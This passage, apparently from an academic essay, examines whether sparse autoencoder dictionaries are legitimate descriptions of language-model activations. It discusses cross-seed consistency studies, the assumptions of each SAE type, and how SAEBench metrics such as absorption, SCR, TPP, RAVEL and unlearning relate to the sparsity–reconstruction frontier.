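The difference between seeds is much larger for TopK SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. Latents have no natural order, so they matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the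 same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Overlap was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with more active latents, and it increased with longer training. ReLU SAEs, the kind Leask and colleagues had trained on GPT-2, overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

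Many of the unshared latents are interpretable. One fires on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 when a model used it to predict where the latent fires. Its assigned partner in the other SAE fires on fragments of longer words, and the similarity between the two latents is only 0.10.

Paulo and Belrose don't give the reconstruction error for each seed, so their results don't show how close these SAEs are on the frontier, but experiments on image models do show this for the SAEs they compare. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained five SAEs in each of three settings on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. Li paired latents across seeds by direction, then removed a latent and its partner in separate runs and compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passes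 if the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change.

| Network and layer | Width | Unexplained variance across seeds | L0 across seeds | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 0.104–0.105 | 552–554 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 0.096 | 221–225 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 0.045 | 76–77 | 70% |

The five SAEs in each setting are practically tied on both scores, yet many of their paired latents do different things. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners, so even the 12% pass rate for DINOv2 layer 6 is well above chance. Splitting explains few of the failures in that setting. Replacing the single partner with a fitted combination of all the second SAE's latents raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560. These SAEs are hardly sparse, and Li trained them on just 4,000 images, so the 12% may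 be unusually low. The SAEs in the last row are much sparser, and 30% of their pairs still fail.

Ties like these are a serious problem for the frontier criterion. If two seeds tie exactly, both dictionaries are genuine perspectives under the plurality claim, and anyone can produce another perspective by changing the random seed, which has nothing to do with the network. If they don't quite tie, a difference in the fourth decimal place of the error is enough for one dictionary to dominate the other, because TopK gives every seed essentially the same L0. Under the exclusion claim, the dominated dictionary is then simply worse. Both results are arbitrary, and a defender who accepts neither has to admit that the two scores aren't enough to tell a perspective from an accident of training.

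### Measuring consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should report how consistent an SAE is across runs, alongside the usual scores. For two dictionaries of width $m$, with directions $a_i$ and $a'_j$, they propose the pairwise mean correlation coefficient:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\cos(a_i,\,a'_{\sigma(i)})\big|$$

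Here $\sigma$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. A value of 1 means the two dictionaries have the same directions, apart from their order and sign.

TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M reached a consistency of 0.80. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so a typical SAE would probably do worse. Consistency also depends heavily on how often a latent fires, with an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common. A language model rated how similar the descriptions of paired latents were, and pairs with close directions scored 8.3 out of 10, while the most dissimilar pairs scored 1.7.

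The average of 0.80 and Paulo and Belrose's 42% differ partly because they measure different things. The average covers all pairs, including poor matches, and uses only the decoder, while Paulo and Belrose require each latent to pass a threshold on both the encoder and the decoder. Their SAEs were also wider and trained on a different part of the model. The two studies still disagree about architecture, since Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ReLU ones and Paulo and Belrose found the reverse.

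In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) also found ReLU SAEs more repeatable. They call a latent stable if a similar direction appears in at least 95% of the other runs. On one layer of GPT-2, a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 62 explained 83.3% of the variance, and 81% of its latents were stable. A TopK SAE of the same width with an L0 of 48 explained 88.2%, but only 56% of its latents were stable. The TopK SAE dominates, so the exclusion claim rules out the ReLU SAE, even though retraining is more likely to reproduce its latents.

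A dictionary that training finds repeatedly can still be wrong. In the toy models of absorption, the wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the right one, so training could produce the same mistake with every seed.

Any such measure also depends on what counts as the same latent. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. In a milder case, one SAE has a single latent where another has two with the same direction, each accounting for half of the original's squared strength. Each half then has a similarity to the original of 1 by direction but $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71, by firing pattern. PW-MCC measures only direction, so it would miss this difference.

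### Are the unshared latents real?

A defender of the plurality claim could reply that the unshared latents correspond to real features. A network may represent far more features than one SAE has latents, so SAEs trained from different seeds would learn different subsets of them.

Toy experiments by Song and colleagues give some support to the idea that runs can disagree even when their latents are mostly right. When an SAE had 160 latents for 80 true features, its agreement with the true directions was 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. With spare latents, several can match the same feature about equally well, and different runs learn different ones. Song and colleagues call this selection ambiguity. When the SAE had only 80 latents for 800 features, agreement with the true directions fell to 0.75 and agreement between runs fell to 0.60. Language-model SAEs are probably closer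 to this second case.

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this variation by averaging the reconstructions of several autoencoders trained from different seeds. But every autoencoder's active latents contribute to the average, so an ensemble of eight uses about eight times as many latents per input as a single autoencoder.

If each seed gave an SAE a sample of features from a fixed pool, enough seeds should eventually recover the whole pool. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M with different seeds and found that about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that falls to zero. Nine seeds are too few to rule out pure sampling, especially if many features are rare, but the result is some evidence against it.

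Gerasimov and colleagues offer another explanation. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and found that the latents that almost never reappear across seeds together occupy a lower-dimensional part of activation space that does recur. They reproduced the effect in a toy model with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly with every seed, while the latents in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself was much more consistent across SAEs than the directions they learned within it.

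SAEs can similarly differ on circular features, because they can divide the circle at different points. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that a language model arranges ages, temperatures and colours along other smooth curves and surfaces, which SAEs trained from different seeds can also divide differently. Two dictionaries that differ only in this way are like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, so it would be odd to count them as two perspectives.

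Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unrepeatable latent arises this way. They found that removing unrepeatable latents affected reconstruction and text prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many to allow for how rarely the unrepeatable ones fire. Descriptions of unrepeatable latents mention word fragments in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents. A researcher who cares about something rare might still want the unrepeatable ones.

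Some of the disagreement is due to short training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was fairly close to the reference, but only 2% of latents had a strict match. After 50 million tokens, 29% did. Most of the dictionary's content was still changing after its scores had nearly stopped changing. Longer training doesn't remove all of the disagreement, because the share of latents that almost never reappear levelled off at about 8% in Gerasimov and colleagues' runs of up to 10 billion tokens.

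If each seed misses real features, dictionaries from two seeds contain different information and are worth combining, but if they only describe the same plane with different directions, one is enough. Their sparsity and reconstruction scores may be almost identical in both cases.

### What each type of SAE assumes

Changing the type of SAE is a more principled source of difference than changing the seed. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, show that each type works best for concepts arranged in a particular way. An encoder first computes a vector $v = W^{\top}x + b$. For ReLU and TopK SAEs, the next step replaces $v$ with the nearest vector in a permitted set $S$:

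$$f(x) = \arg\min_{\pi \in S}\ \lVert \pi - v \rVert_2^2$$

For a ReLU SAE, $S$ contains every vector without negative entries. For a TopK SAE, the vectors in $S$ must also have at most $k$ nonzero entries. If $v = (3, 2, -1)$, ReLU gives $(3, 2, 0)$ and TopK with $k=1$ gives $(3, 0, 0)$.

These rules limit where in activation space a latent can fire. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK latent fires only if it is among the $k$ strongest, so the region where it fires depends on the other latents and is made up of wedges. TopK can therefore isolate concepts only if they lie at different angles and, because $k$ is the same for every input, occupy the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues call this correspondence between encoder and data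 a duality.

Suppose three concepts lie along one direction at strengths 1, 2 and 3. No ReLU latent can fire for the middle concept alone, because any flat boundary leaves at least one of the others on the middle concept's side. TopK without offsets can't isolate the middle concept either, because rescaling an activation doesn't change which latents are strongest.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the theory on concepts that break these assumptions, first in synthetic data and then in real activations. One test uses concepts that occupy different numbers of dimensions. A fixed $k$ can't suit both a concept that needs one latent and another that needs ten, and SAEs that didn't allow for this variation missed concepts. The researchers also designed SpaDE, a new type of SAE that allows for varying dimensions and for concepts that no flat boundary separates. It found concepts that the other types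 missed.

A ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE can therefore differ for a reason we could state before training either of them. Each type will still describe concepts badly if they violate its assumptions, however good its scores. But networks probably contain several kinds of concepts, so each type may describe some of them better than the other does. Differences between two seeds of one type can't be explained this way, because their assumptions are identical.

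### What would make a dictionary a distinct perspective?

To offer a different view of the network, an undominated dictionary should also contain information that its rival lacks. Stitching can test this by checking whether each dictionary's latents improve the other's reconstruction. If one dictionary splits the other's latents into finer ones, the finer latents should differ from one another in their effects on the network, since otherwise the split has only added labels. A researcher can check this by removing them one at a time, as Li did.

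The difference also has to be repeatable and larger than the difference between two seeds at the same setting. In a rough comparison using figures from Leask and colleagues, about 57% of the latents in their 1,536-latent SAE have a close counterpart in the 768-latent SAE, compared with 94% between SAEs of equal width, so width has a far larger effect than the seed. Two seeds of the TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M share only 42% of their latents under a stricter matching rule. For SAEs like these, a 57% overlap between two widths would be little evidence that width mattered.

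Finally, the difference should have a reason that someone can state and test. Width, sparsity and the assumptions of an SAE type can provide one. For example, the sparsity penalty gives a reason to expect more latents for combinations in a wider dictionary, and researchers can look for them with a meta-SAE. If only the seed changes, we can predict that something will differ, but not what.

Dictionaries B and E in the invented example have identical scores. They could be a ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE that each detect concepts the other misses, or the same SAE trained twice. The plurality claim gives them equal standing in both cases, but only in the first would there be good reason to call them two perspectives on the network.

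## What do the larger evaluation suites measure?

Two SAEs can have almost identical sparsity and reconstruction scores but different latents, so researchers need other measurements to tell whether one is better. By 2024, these included tests on board-game networks with known features and ratings of latents by language models. But each covered only one aspect of an SAE, and Karvonen and colleagues note that many researchers kept relying on the sparsity–reconstruction curve. Karvonen and colleagues consider a good curve necessary but not sufficient, and cite absorption and latents for combinations of concepts as known problems with sparsity.

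SAEBench, a suite of eight metrics, came out in beta in December 2024. The paper followed in March 2025 and appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, later that year. It evaluates over 200 SAEs trained for the purpose, of seven types: ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and P-anneal, a ReLU variant whose sparsity penalty changes during training. The SAEs were trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Pythia-160M, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 and target L0s from 20 to 640. They all saw the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data can't explain differences in score.

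SAEBench sorts its metrics by the ability they test: reconstruction, interpretability, detecting concepts and separating concepts. Sorting them by what they need is more useful for judging the frontier criterion. Some need only the network and ordinary text, some need a language model as a judge, and most need concepts that people have already labelled.

### Measures that need only the network

L0, reconstruction error and loss recovered belong in this group. SAEBench computes loss recovered on 3,200 short passages of web text.

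A decomposition can score high on loss recovered without giving a readable description. For comparison, SAEBench includes principal component analysis, which describes activations using perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. With all 2,304 directions, it rebuilds a Gemma-2-2B activation perfectly and so recovers all of the loss, but like Dennett's bit map, it compresses nothing. Loss recovered is therefore of little use without L0.

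None of the eight metrics directly penalises duplicate latents. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measure duplication by counting pairs of latents whose directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. In some of these pairs, the latents have nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In one TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, a latent that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose" have directions with a similarity of 0.74. The two latents fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to activations where neither latent was active, both changed the network's output in nearly the same way.

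Dividing a direction like this costs nothing in L0 or reconstruction error, because only one of the latents has to fire at a time.

### A language model as judge

Automated interpretability tests whether a short description of a latent predicts when it fires. SAEBench picks 1,000 latents at random from those that fire at least once. For each one, GPT-4o-mini reads passages that activate the latent, with the relevant tokens marked, and writes a description. A judge then receives the description and 14 unmarked passages in random order. Ten are random, two activate the latent most strongly, and two are sampled with a bias towards stronger activations. The judge predicts which passages make the latent fire, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

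A high average means that most latents follow patterns that a language model can describe. The useful part of the scale starts well above zero, because a judge that always answers "no" gets 10 of the 14 passages right, or 71%, if none of the ten random passages makes the latent fire.

A describable pattern might also come from the text more than from what the network has learned. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with its initial random weights. The SAEs trained on the random copy scored only slightly lower on automated interpretability. Random weights still turn different words into different activations, so a latent can respond consistently to a word and be easy to describe.

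Zhang and Wang object that yes-or-no predictions ignore how strongly a latent fires. In their alternative, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), the judge sees three passages whose activations are low, medium and high for that latent, and must rank them using only the description. Only a perfect order counts, so guessing succeeds one time in six. They tested the method on 80 artificial latents, comparing the correct description with one that swapped the high and medium cases. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22.

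"Dominance" in DAME has nothing to do with one dictionary dominating another. It is a latent's average share of the total activation:

$$\bar\rho_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}\right]$$

Zhang and Wang divide latents into four groups by this share and test some from each, reasoning that a misleading description does more harm when the latent accounts for much of the activation. Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge ordered the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the top quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. This gap suggests that a plain average over latents slightly overstates the score of those that contribute most.

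DAME may be too strict in one respect. It would give a low score to a latent that fires for a single clear concept if no short description could predict how strongly the latent fires.

### Detecting labelled concepts

The other six SAEBench metrics rely on labelled concepts such as a person's profession or the first letter of a word.

K-sparse probing measures whether one latent or a handful is enough to detect such a concept. SAEBench runs it on 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets covering professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. For each task, the procedure averages each latent's strength over each passage. It picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between passages with and without the concept, then trains a simple classifier on those $k$ numbers. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new passages, usually with $k=1$.

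That latent need not represent the concept itself. For example, a latent for common French function words would detect French very well. The classifier also sets its own threshold, so firing weakly on many unrelated passages may not lower a latent's score. A sensible baseline is about 0.65, the accuracy from probing the entries of the raw activation in the same way. With one latent per task, the 35 tasks test at most 35 latents out of as many as 65,000.

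SAEBench has since added a broader version based on 113 datasets that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Some of the tasks are much harder, such as telling whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The classifiers are also fitted more carefully, with settings chosen by cross-validation.

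Kantamneni and colleagues originally used the datasets to test whether SAEs help someone who could use ordinary methods instead. For each dataset, they chose whichever of five standard kinds of classifier performed best on validation data. Then they added SAE-based classifiers to the options and chose again. This did not improve performance on average, even when training examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. The comparison tests whether SAEs are worth using for classification at all, which ranking SAEs against one another does not.

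Minegishi and colleagues use the meanings of ambiguous words as labels. Their test, PS-Eval, has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. Half the pairs use the word in the same sense and half in different senses, such as "space" meaning outer space in one sentence and a gap between teeth in the other. For each sentence, they find the latent that fires most strongly on the word. This top latent should be the same when the senses match and different when they don't.

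An SAE that fires at random does as well as possible on the different-sense pairs, because its top latent almost always changes. Minegishi and colleagues therefore recommend judging the results on both kinds of pairs together. They also acknowledge that the most active latent may be unrelated to the word's meaning.

PS-Eval also fixes how finely a word's senses are divided. It treats an open space in the jungle and the space between someone's teeth as the same sense of "space", so an SAE with a separate latent for each scores lower, even though it has only divided the sense more finely. This is a problem if coarse and fine dictionaries can both be legitimate.

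The absorption metric concerns the first letters of words. For each letter, a classifier trained directly on the network's activations provides a reference direction $p$. Sparse probing then finds the SAE's main latent for the letter. More latents are added as long as each one improves detection by at least a set amount, so that ordinary feature splitting doesn't count as absorption.

For each word that the reference classifier gets right, let $C_{\text{main}}$ be the main latents' contribution along $p$ and $C_{\text{other}}$ the contribution of other latents that point partly the same way. If the main latents fall short of the activation's full component along $p$, then

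$$\text{absorption} = \frac{C_{\text{other}}}{C_{\text{other}} + C_{\text{main}}}$$

If other latents contribute 3 and the main ones contribute 2, the result is 0.6. SAEBench reports one minus the average, so a high score means the letter latents mostly fire where you would expect from their labels.

An SAE can also score well on absorption because it has few working latents. In the beta version, ReLU SAEs seemed to have relatively little absorption. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any type. They attribute the earlier result to the large share of latents that never fired.

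### Removing a concept

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measure whether setting a few latents to zero removes one concept and leaves others intact. Removing a concept requires finding every latent that carries it, whereas one good latent is enough to detect it.

SCR begins with a deliberately biased classifier. Suppose an experimenter trains a classifier on the network's activations to distinguish professors from nurses, using a training set in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier will probably rely partly on gender. The experimenter then uses a separate gender classifier to find the latents that contribute most to predicting gender, sets, say, the top 20 to zero, and tests the profession classifier on a balanced set.

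The following numbers are invented. The balanced set has 100 biographies of each kind, and the table shows how many the classifier gets right.

| Classifier | Male professors | Female nurses | Female professors | Male nurses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 95 | 95 | 30 | 30 | 62.5% |
| Biased, SAE 1's gender latents at zero | 90 | 90 | 75 | 75 | 82.5% |
| Biased, SAE 2's gender latents at zero | 70 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 65.0% |
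| Trained on balanced data | 93 | 93 | 92 | 92 | 92.5% |

The score is the share of the possible improvement that zeroing the latents achieves:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{zeroed}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

SAE 1 scores 20/30, or 0.67, and SAE 2 scores 2.5/30, or 0.08. SAE 2's gender latents also carry information about profession, so zeroing them reduces the classifier's bias but makes it worse at identifying professions. The score doesn't distinguish this failure from one in which the top 20 latents hold only a little of the gender information and accuracy on female professors and male nurses stays near 30.

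SAEBench adds the SAE's reconstruction error back before it tests the classifier, so that only the zeroed latents change the activation. Poor reconstruction therefore doesn't directly lower the score, although zeroing latents can't remove any gender information in the error. Zeroing a fixed number of latents can also favour coarse dictionaries. If a wide dictionary divides gender among 50 clean latents, zeroing 20 of them leaves much of the concept in place.

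TPP doesn't need correlated labels. It uses one yes-or-no classifier for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. Zeroing the latents for dentists should harm the dentist classifier and spare the others. If $A_j$ is the normal accuracy of the classifier for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy with the latents for class $i$ at zero, then

$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

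If each class's own classifier falls from 95% to 70% and the others fall from 95% to 93%, the score is 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23. Karvonen and colleagues print these differences in the reverse order, which would make a good score negative.

A high TPP score means that different classes depend on different latents. It does not show that the network learned anything about the classes, since SAEs on an untrained Pythia-1B scored higher than SAEs on the trained one. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing the two scores directly, because the classifiers start from different accuracies, but the SAEs on the untrained network still scored respectably.

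### Changing the network's answers

SCR and TPP test classifiers that researchers have added, while RAVEL and the unlearning metric test the network's own answers after researchers change its latents.

RAVEL measures whether an edit can change one fact and leave related facts alone. For example, an experimenter might try to make the network place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The SAE encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo". The experimenter then copies some latent strengths from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the network. Training on 7,000 labelled examples determines which latents to copy. The score averages the success rates for changing the chosen attribute and for preserving the others.

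An edit with no effect would score about 0.5, because it would never change the chosen attribute and would always preserve the others. The score doesn't reward using few latents, so a high score is possible even if each attribute is spread over many. As an upper reference point, Karvonen and colleagues used a method that learns its own directions from labelled examples, which scored 0.87. Unlike SCR and TPP, RAVEL leaves out the reconstruction error, so an SAE that loses important information can score lower as a result.

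The unlearning metric measures whether suppressing latents can remove dangerous biological knowledge without harming other abilities. SAEBench selects 10 or 20 latents that fire often on hazardous biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia articles, and forces them to a large negative value whenever they fire. The network then answers multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, US history, geography, computer science and human ageing. SAEBench tries several settings, keeps those that preserve at least 99% accuracy on the other subjects, and reports the lowest accuracy on hazardous biology, where lower accuracy means more successful unlearning.

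Picking the best of several settings favours lucky results. Success also doesn't show that the latents isolate dangerous knowledge. Latents for biology in general could pass if suppressing them ruined the answers to every technical biology question, and most of that damage wouldn't show up in the control subjects. Pushing a few latents far below zero can also disrupt an answer even when most of the relevant knowledge lies elsewhere.

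### Which metrics bear on legitimacy?

The metrics also differ in which parts of the SAE and the network they test:

| Metric | Needs besides the network and text | Uses the latents' directions | Runs the network on changed activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | nothing | yes | yes |
| Automated interpretability | a language model as judge | no | no |
| K-sparse probing | labelled concepts | no | no |
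| Absorption | labelled concepts | yes | no |
| SCR | labelled concepts | yes | no |
| TPP | labelled concepts | yes | no |
| RAVEL | labelled concepts | yes | yes |
| Unlearning | labelled concepts | yes | yes |

Automated interpretability and sparse probing scores depend only on when latents fire. Shuffling the directions among the latents would ruin the reconstructions but leave both scores unchanged, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* confirmed on a real SAE. These metrics therefore can't show that a dictionary's directions describe the network. They mainly show that the latents are easy to name or find, which is useful. On Millhouse's proposal, ease of interpretation also counts towards a pattern's reality, but that supports a dictionary only if there is other evidence that the pattern belongs to the network.

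SCR and TPP depend on the dictionary's directions, but the network may not use gender or profession in the way the added classifiers do. They measure how conveniently a dictionary separates concepts that a person wants to separate. Unlearning tests the network itself, but the intervention is so blunt that success is better evidence that the dictionary is useful than that its decomposition is correct.

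Loss recovered, absorption and RAVEL have more bearing on legitimacy. Loss recovered shows whether the dictionary as a whole keeps what the network needs, but not whether any particular latent is right. The absorption metric can show that a latent's obvious label is wrong, using a reference direction that doesn't come from the SAE. Chanin and colleagues' original version also required the absorbing latent to affect the network's answer. SAEBench dropped this requirement because the effect disappears in later layers, after the network has moved the information to another position in the text. This makes the metric usable at every layer but weakens its connection to what the network does.

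RAVEL comes closest to the authentication that Creţu asks of scientists. Before anyone chooses an SAE, the network's correct answers show that it has information about the country and language of Paris. The test then links groups of latents to those answers. But using labels to search for latents could make almost any dictionary look good. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with directions or firing patterns tied to random values scored 0.73 on this kind of editing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

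A low score on a labelled concept is also hard to interpret, because the network itself might not represent the concept well, in which case the SAE shouldn't be penalized for missing it. The labelled metrics showed quite different patterns on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the smaller network has weaker representations of concepts such as spelling and professions. *SynthSAEBench* avoids this problem because its features are known in advance, but it uses only synthetic data.

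Zhang and Wang try to derive what the metrics should measure from an explicit goal. They want latents and concepts to correspond one to one, so that attributing an answer to a latent shows which concept is responsible. This gives them four requirements: no duplicate latents, no missing concepts, no latents with several meanings and no unused latents. They add sparsity as a fifth, since an explanation with a thousand parts would be unusable even if every part were clear.

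As Zhang and Wang recognise, the correspondence is with a set of concepts at some chosen level of detail. A narrow dictionary could have one latent for "dog" and a wide one could have a latent for each breed. Each could meet all five requirements for its own set of concepts and fail them for the other's. A defender of the plurality claim could accept both dictionaries on those terms, but would first have to say which concepts each one is supposed to capture. Sparsity and reconstruction scores don't identify those concepts.

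## Do the other metrics agree with the frontier and with each other?

SAEBench lets us test the frontier criterion on a real language model, because its SAEs are matched closely enough that score differences between types are mostly due to the type. If the exclusion claim is right, a type with a poor sparsity–reconstruction curve should also do worse on the other metrics. If the plurality claim is right, the types with the best curves should not misdescribe the network. Unless stated otherwise, the SAEBench results below are for SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, where Karvonen and colleagues found the clearest differences.

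### How the SAE types rank

The seven types have clearly separate curves below an L0 of 100. The table compares their ranking by loss recovered with their results on other metrics.

| SAE type | Order by loss recovered, L0 below 100 | Results on other metrics |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 1 | hard to tell from the next three types and p-anneal on most |
| TopK | 2 | as for BatchTopK |
| JumpReLU | 3 | as for BatchTopK |
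| Gated | 4 | more absorption than p-anneal |
| Matryoshka | 5 | best on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL for L0s of 40 to 200 |
| P-anneal | 6 | less absorption than Gated |
| ReLU | 7 | worst on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL |

BatchTopK has the best curve in this range, so it dominates the other six types in the ordinary sense, and the exclusion claim rules out all six.

Dismissing ReLU SAEs looks fairly safe. They recover the least loss, and every other type beats them on four other metrics. In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues wrote that researchers optimising the sparsity–reconstruction tradeoff had adopted TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and that these had much worse absorption than ReLU SAEs. That result would have counted strongly against the exclusion claim, but training the ReLU SAEs better reversed it.

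Above an L0 of 200, ReLU SAEs lead all other types on one metric, probing with a single latent, and are about level with them on unlearning. The probing lead probably deserves little weight, because all the SAEs score within a narrow range on that metric and a latent can score well on it even if it fires weakly on unrelated text.

The other metrics give less support to the exclusion claim for the types in the middle. Gated SAEs recover more loss than p-anneal SAEs, but p-anneal SAEs consistently have less absorption. Karvonen and colleagues found it difficult to tell TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and p-anneal SAEs apart on their other metrics, although these types were designed mainly to improve reconstruction. Between L0s of 100 and 500, most types become comparable on loss recovered too, and only p-anneal and ReLU SAEs remain clearly behind. Calling a TopK SAE "simply worse" than a BatchTopK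 SAE seems an overstatement, since the gap between them shrinks as L0 rises and hardly shows up on the other metrics.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs are the hardest case for the exclusion claim. Bussmann and colleagues give some exact figures for SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
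| Latents used for each first letter, on average | 3 | 1 |

The BatchTopK SAE has the same width and L0 as the Matryoshka SAE but a lower error, so it dominates the Matryoshka SAE. However, its first-letter latents fail to activate on a large share of the words they appear to represent, while the Matryoshka SAE's latents miss few. This also counts against the plurality claim, because the SAE with the best curve still gives a misleading picture of which words start with which letter.

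Bussmann and colleagues expected the worse reconstruction, because nested training largely stops an SAE from using absorption to reduce the number of active latents. The correct dictionary in the four-feature toy model was dominated for the same reason. A dictionary that keeps its general latents intact should therefore be slightly behind the frontier whenever the network's features form hierarchies.

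Bussmann and colleagues also built their own toy model, a tree of general and specific features, and trained both kinds of SAE on it with as many latents as features. The ordinary SAE showed the usual absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the whole tree with only small errors.

Matryoshka SAEs were designed to prevent absorption, so their low absorption rate is not very surprising. Their leads on SCR, TPP and RAVEL are less predictable, and therefore more interesting. Karvonen and colleagues report a margin of 30–40% on SCR and absorption. The SAE types rank in the same order on SCR and TPP with 5 or 50 latents zeroed, but not with 500. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* concludes that SCR and TPP are too unreliable to use. Without those two metrics, Matryoshka SAEs still lead on absorption and RAVEL, and are best or close to best on probing.

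Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs are often no better than other types. Their advantage is smaller in narrower dictionaries and may disappear there, and on Pythia-160M they have no advantage on SCR. The SAEBench and Matryoshka papers share two authors, Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda, so the papers are not independent evidence.

Training time may also complicate the comparison, because the nested objectives made training take about 50% longer on the same text. Matching computation instead of text would let the BatchTopK SAE train on more text. That would probably improve its reconstruction but is unlikely to reduce absorption, which Karvonen and colleagues found gets worse as training goes on.

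The measure of error partly determines whether Matryoshka SAEs are dominated. They explain slightly less variance than BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity tested. At an L0 of 40, the network also predicts text less well with their reconstructions. At larger L0s, it predicts about equally well with either type's, so a comparison by prediction loss might not exclude Matryoshka SAEs.

### Wider dictionaries

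Loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improve for every SAE type as the width grows from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Absorption gets worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR falls for most types but generally rises for Matryoshka SAEs. It also generally rises for ReLU SAEs between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, although they still have the lowest scores.

A dictionary can become easier to interpret but less reliable as it grows. In a small language model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found that a 300-latent SAE had a latent that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. An SAE with 1,000 latents had a separate latent for "Lily", and its general latent no longer fired on that name. The "Lily" latent is very easy to describe, which raises the average interpretability score, but someone who relied on the general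 latent would conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had a latent for each name and a latent for female names that fired on both.

Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents zeroed in SCR from 5 to 500, in case a fixed number favoured narrow dictionaries. For most dictionary types, the wider ones still did worse. They think feature splitting and absorption are more likely causes. The widest SAEs may also have been undertrained, but more training would probably have increased their absorption.

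The same pattern holds in Gemma Scope, an open collection of JumpReLU SAEs with up to a million latents. Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs from three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Wider SAEs recovered more loss and had more interpretable latents, but did worse on absorption, SCR and TPP. Width has a less regular effect on probing. In the beta results, wider dictionaries were strictly worse at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, and results at later layers were mixed.

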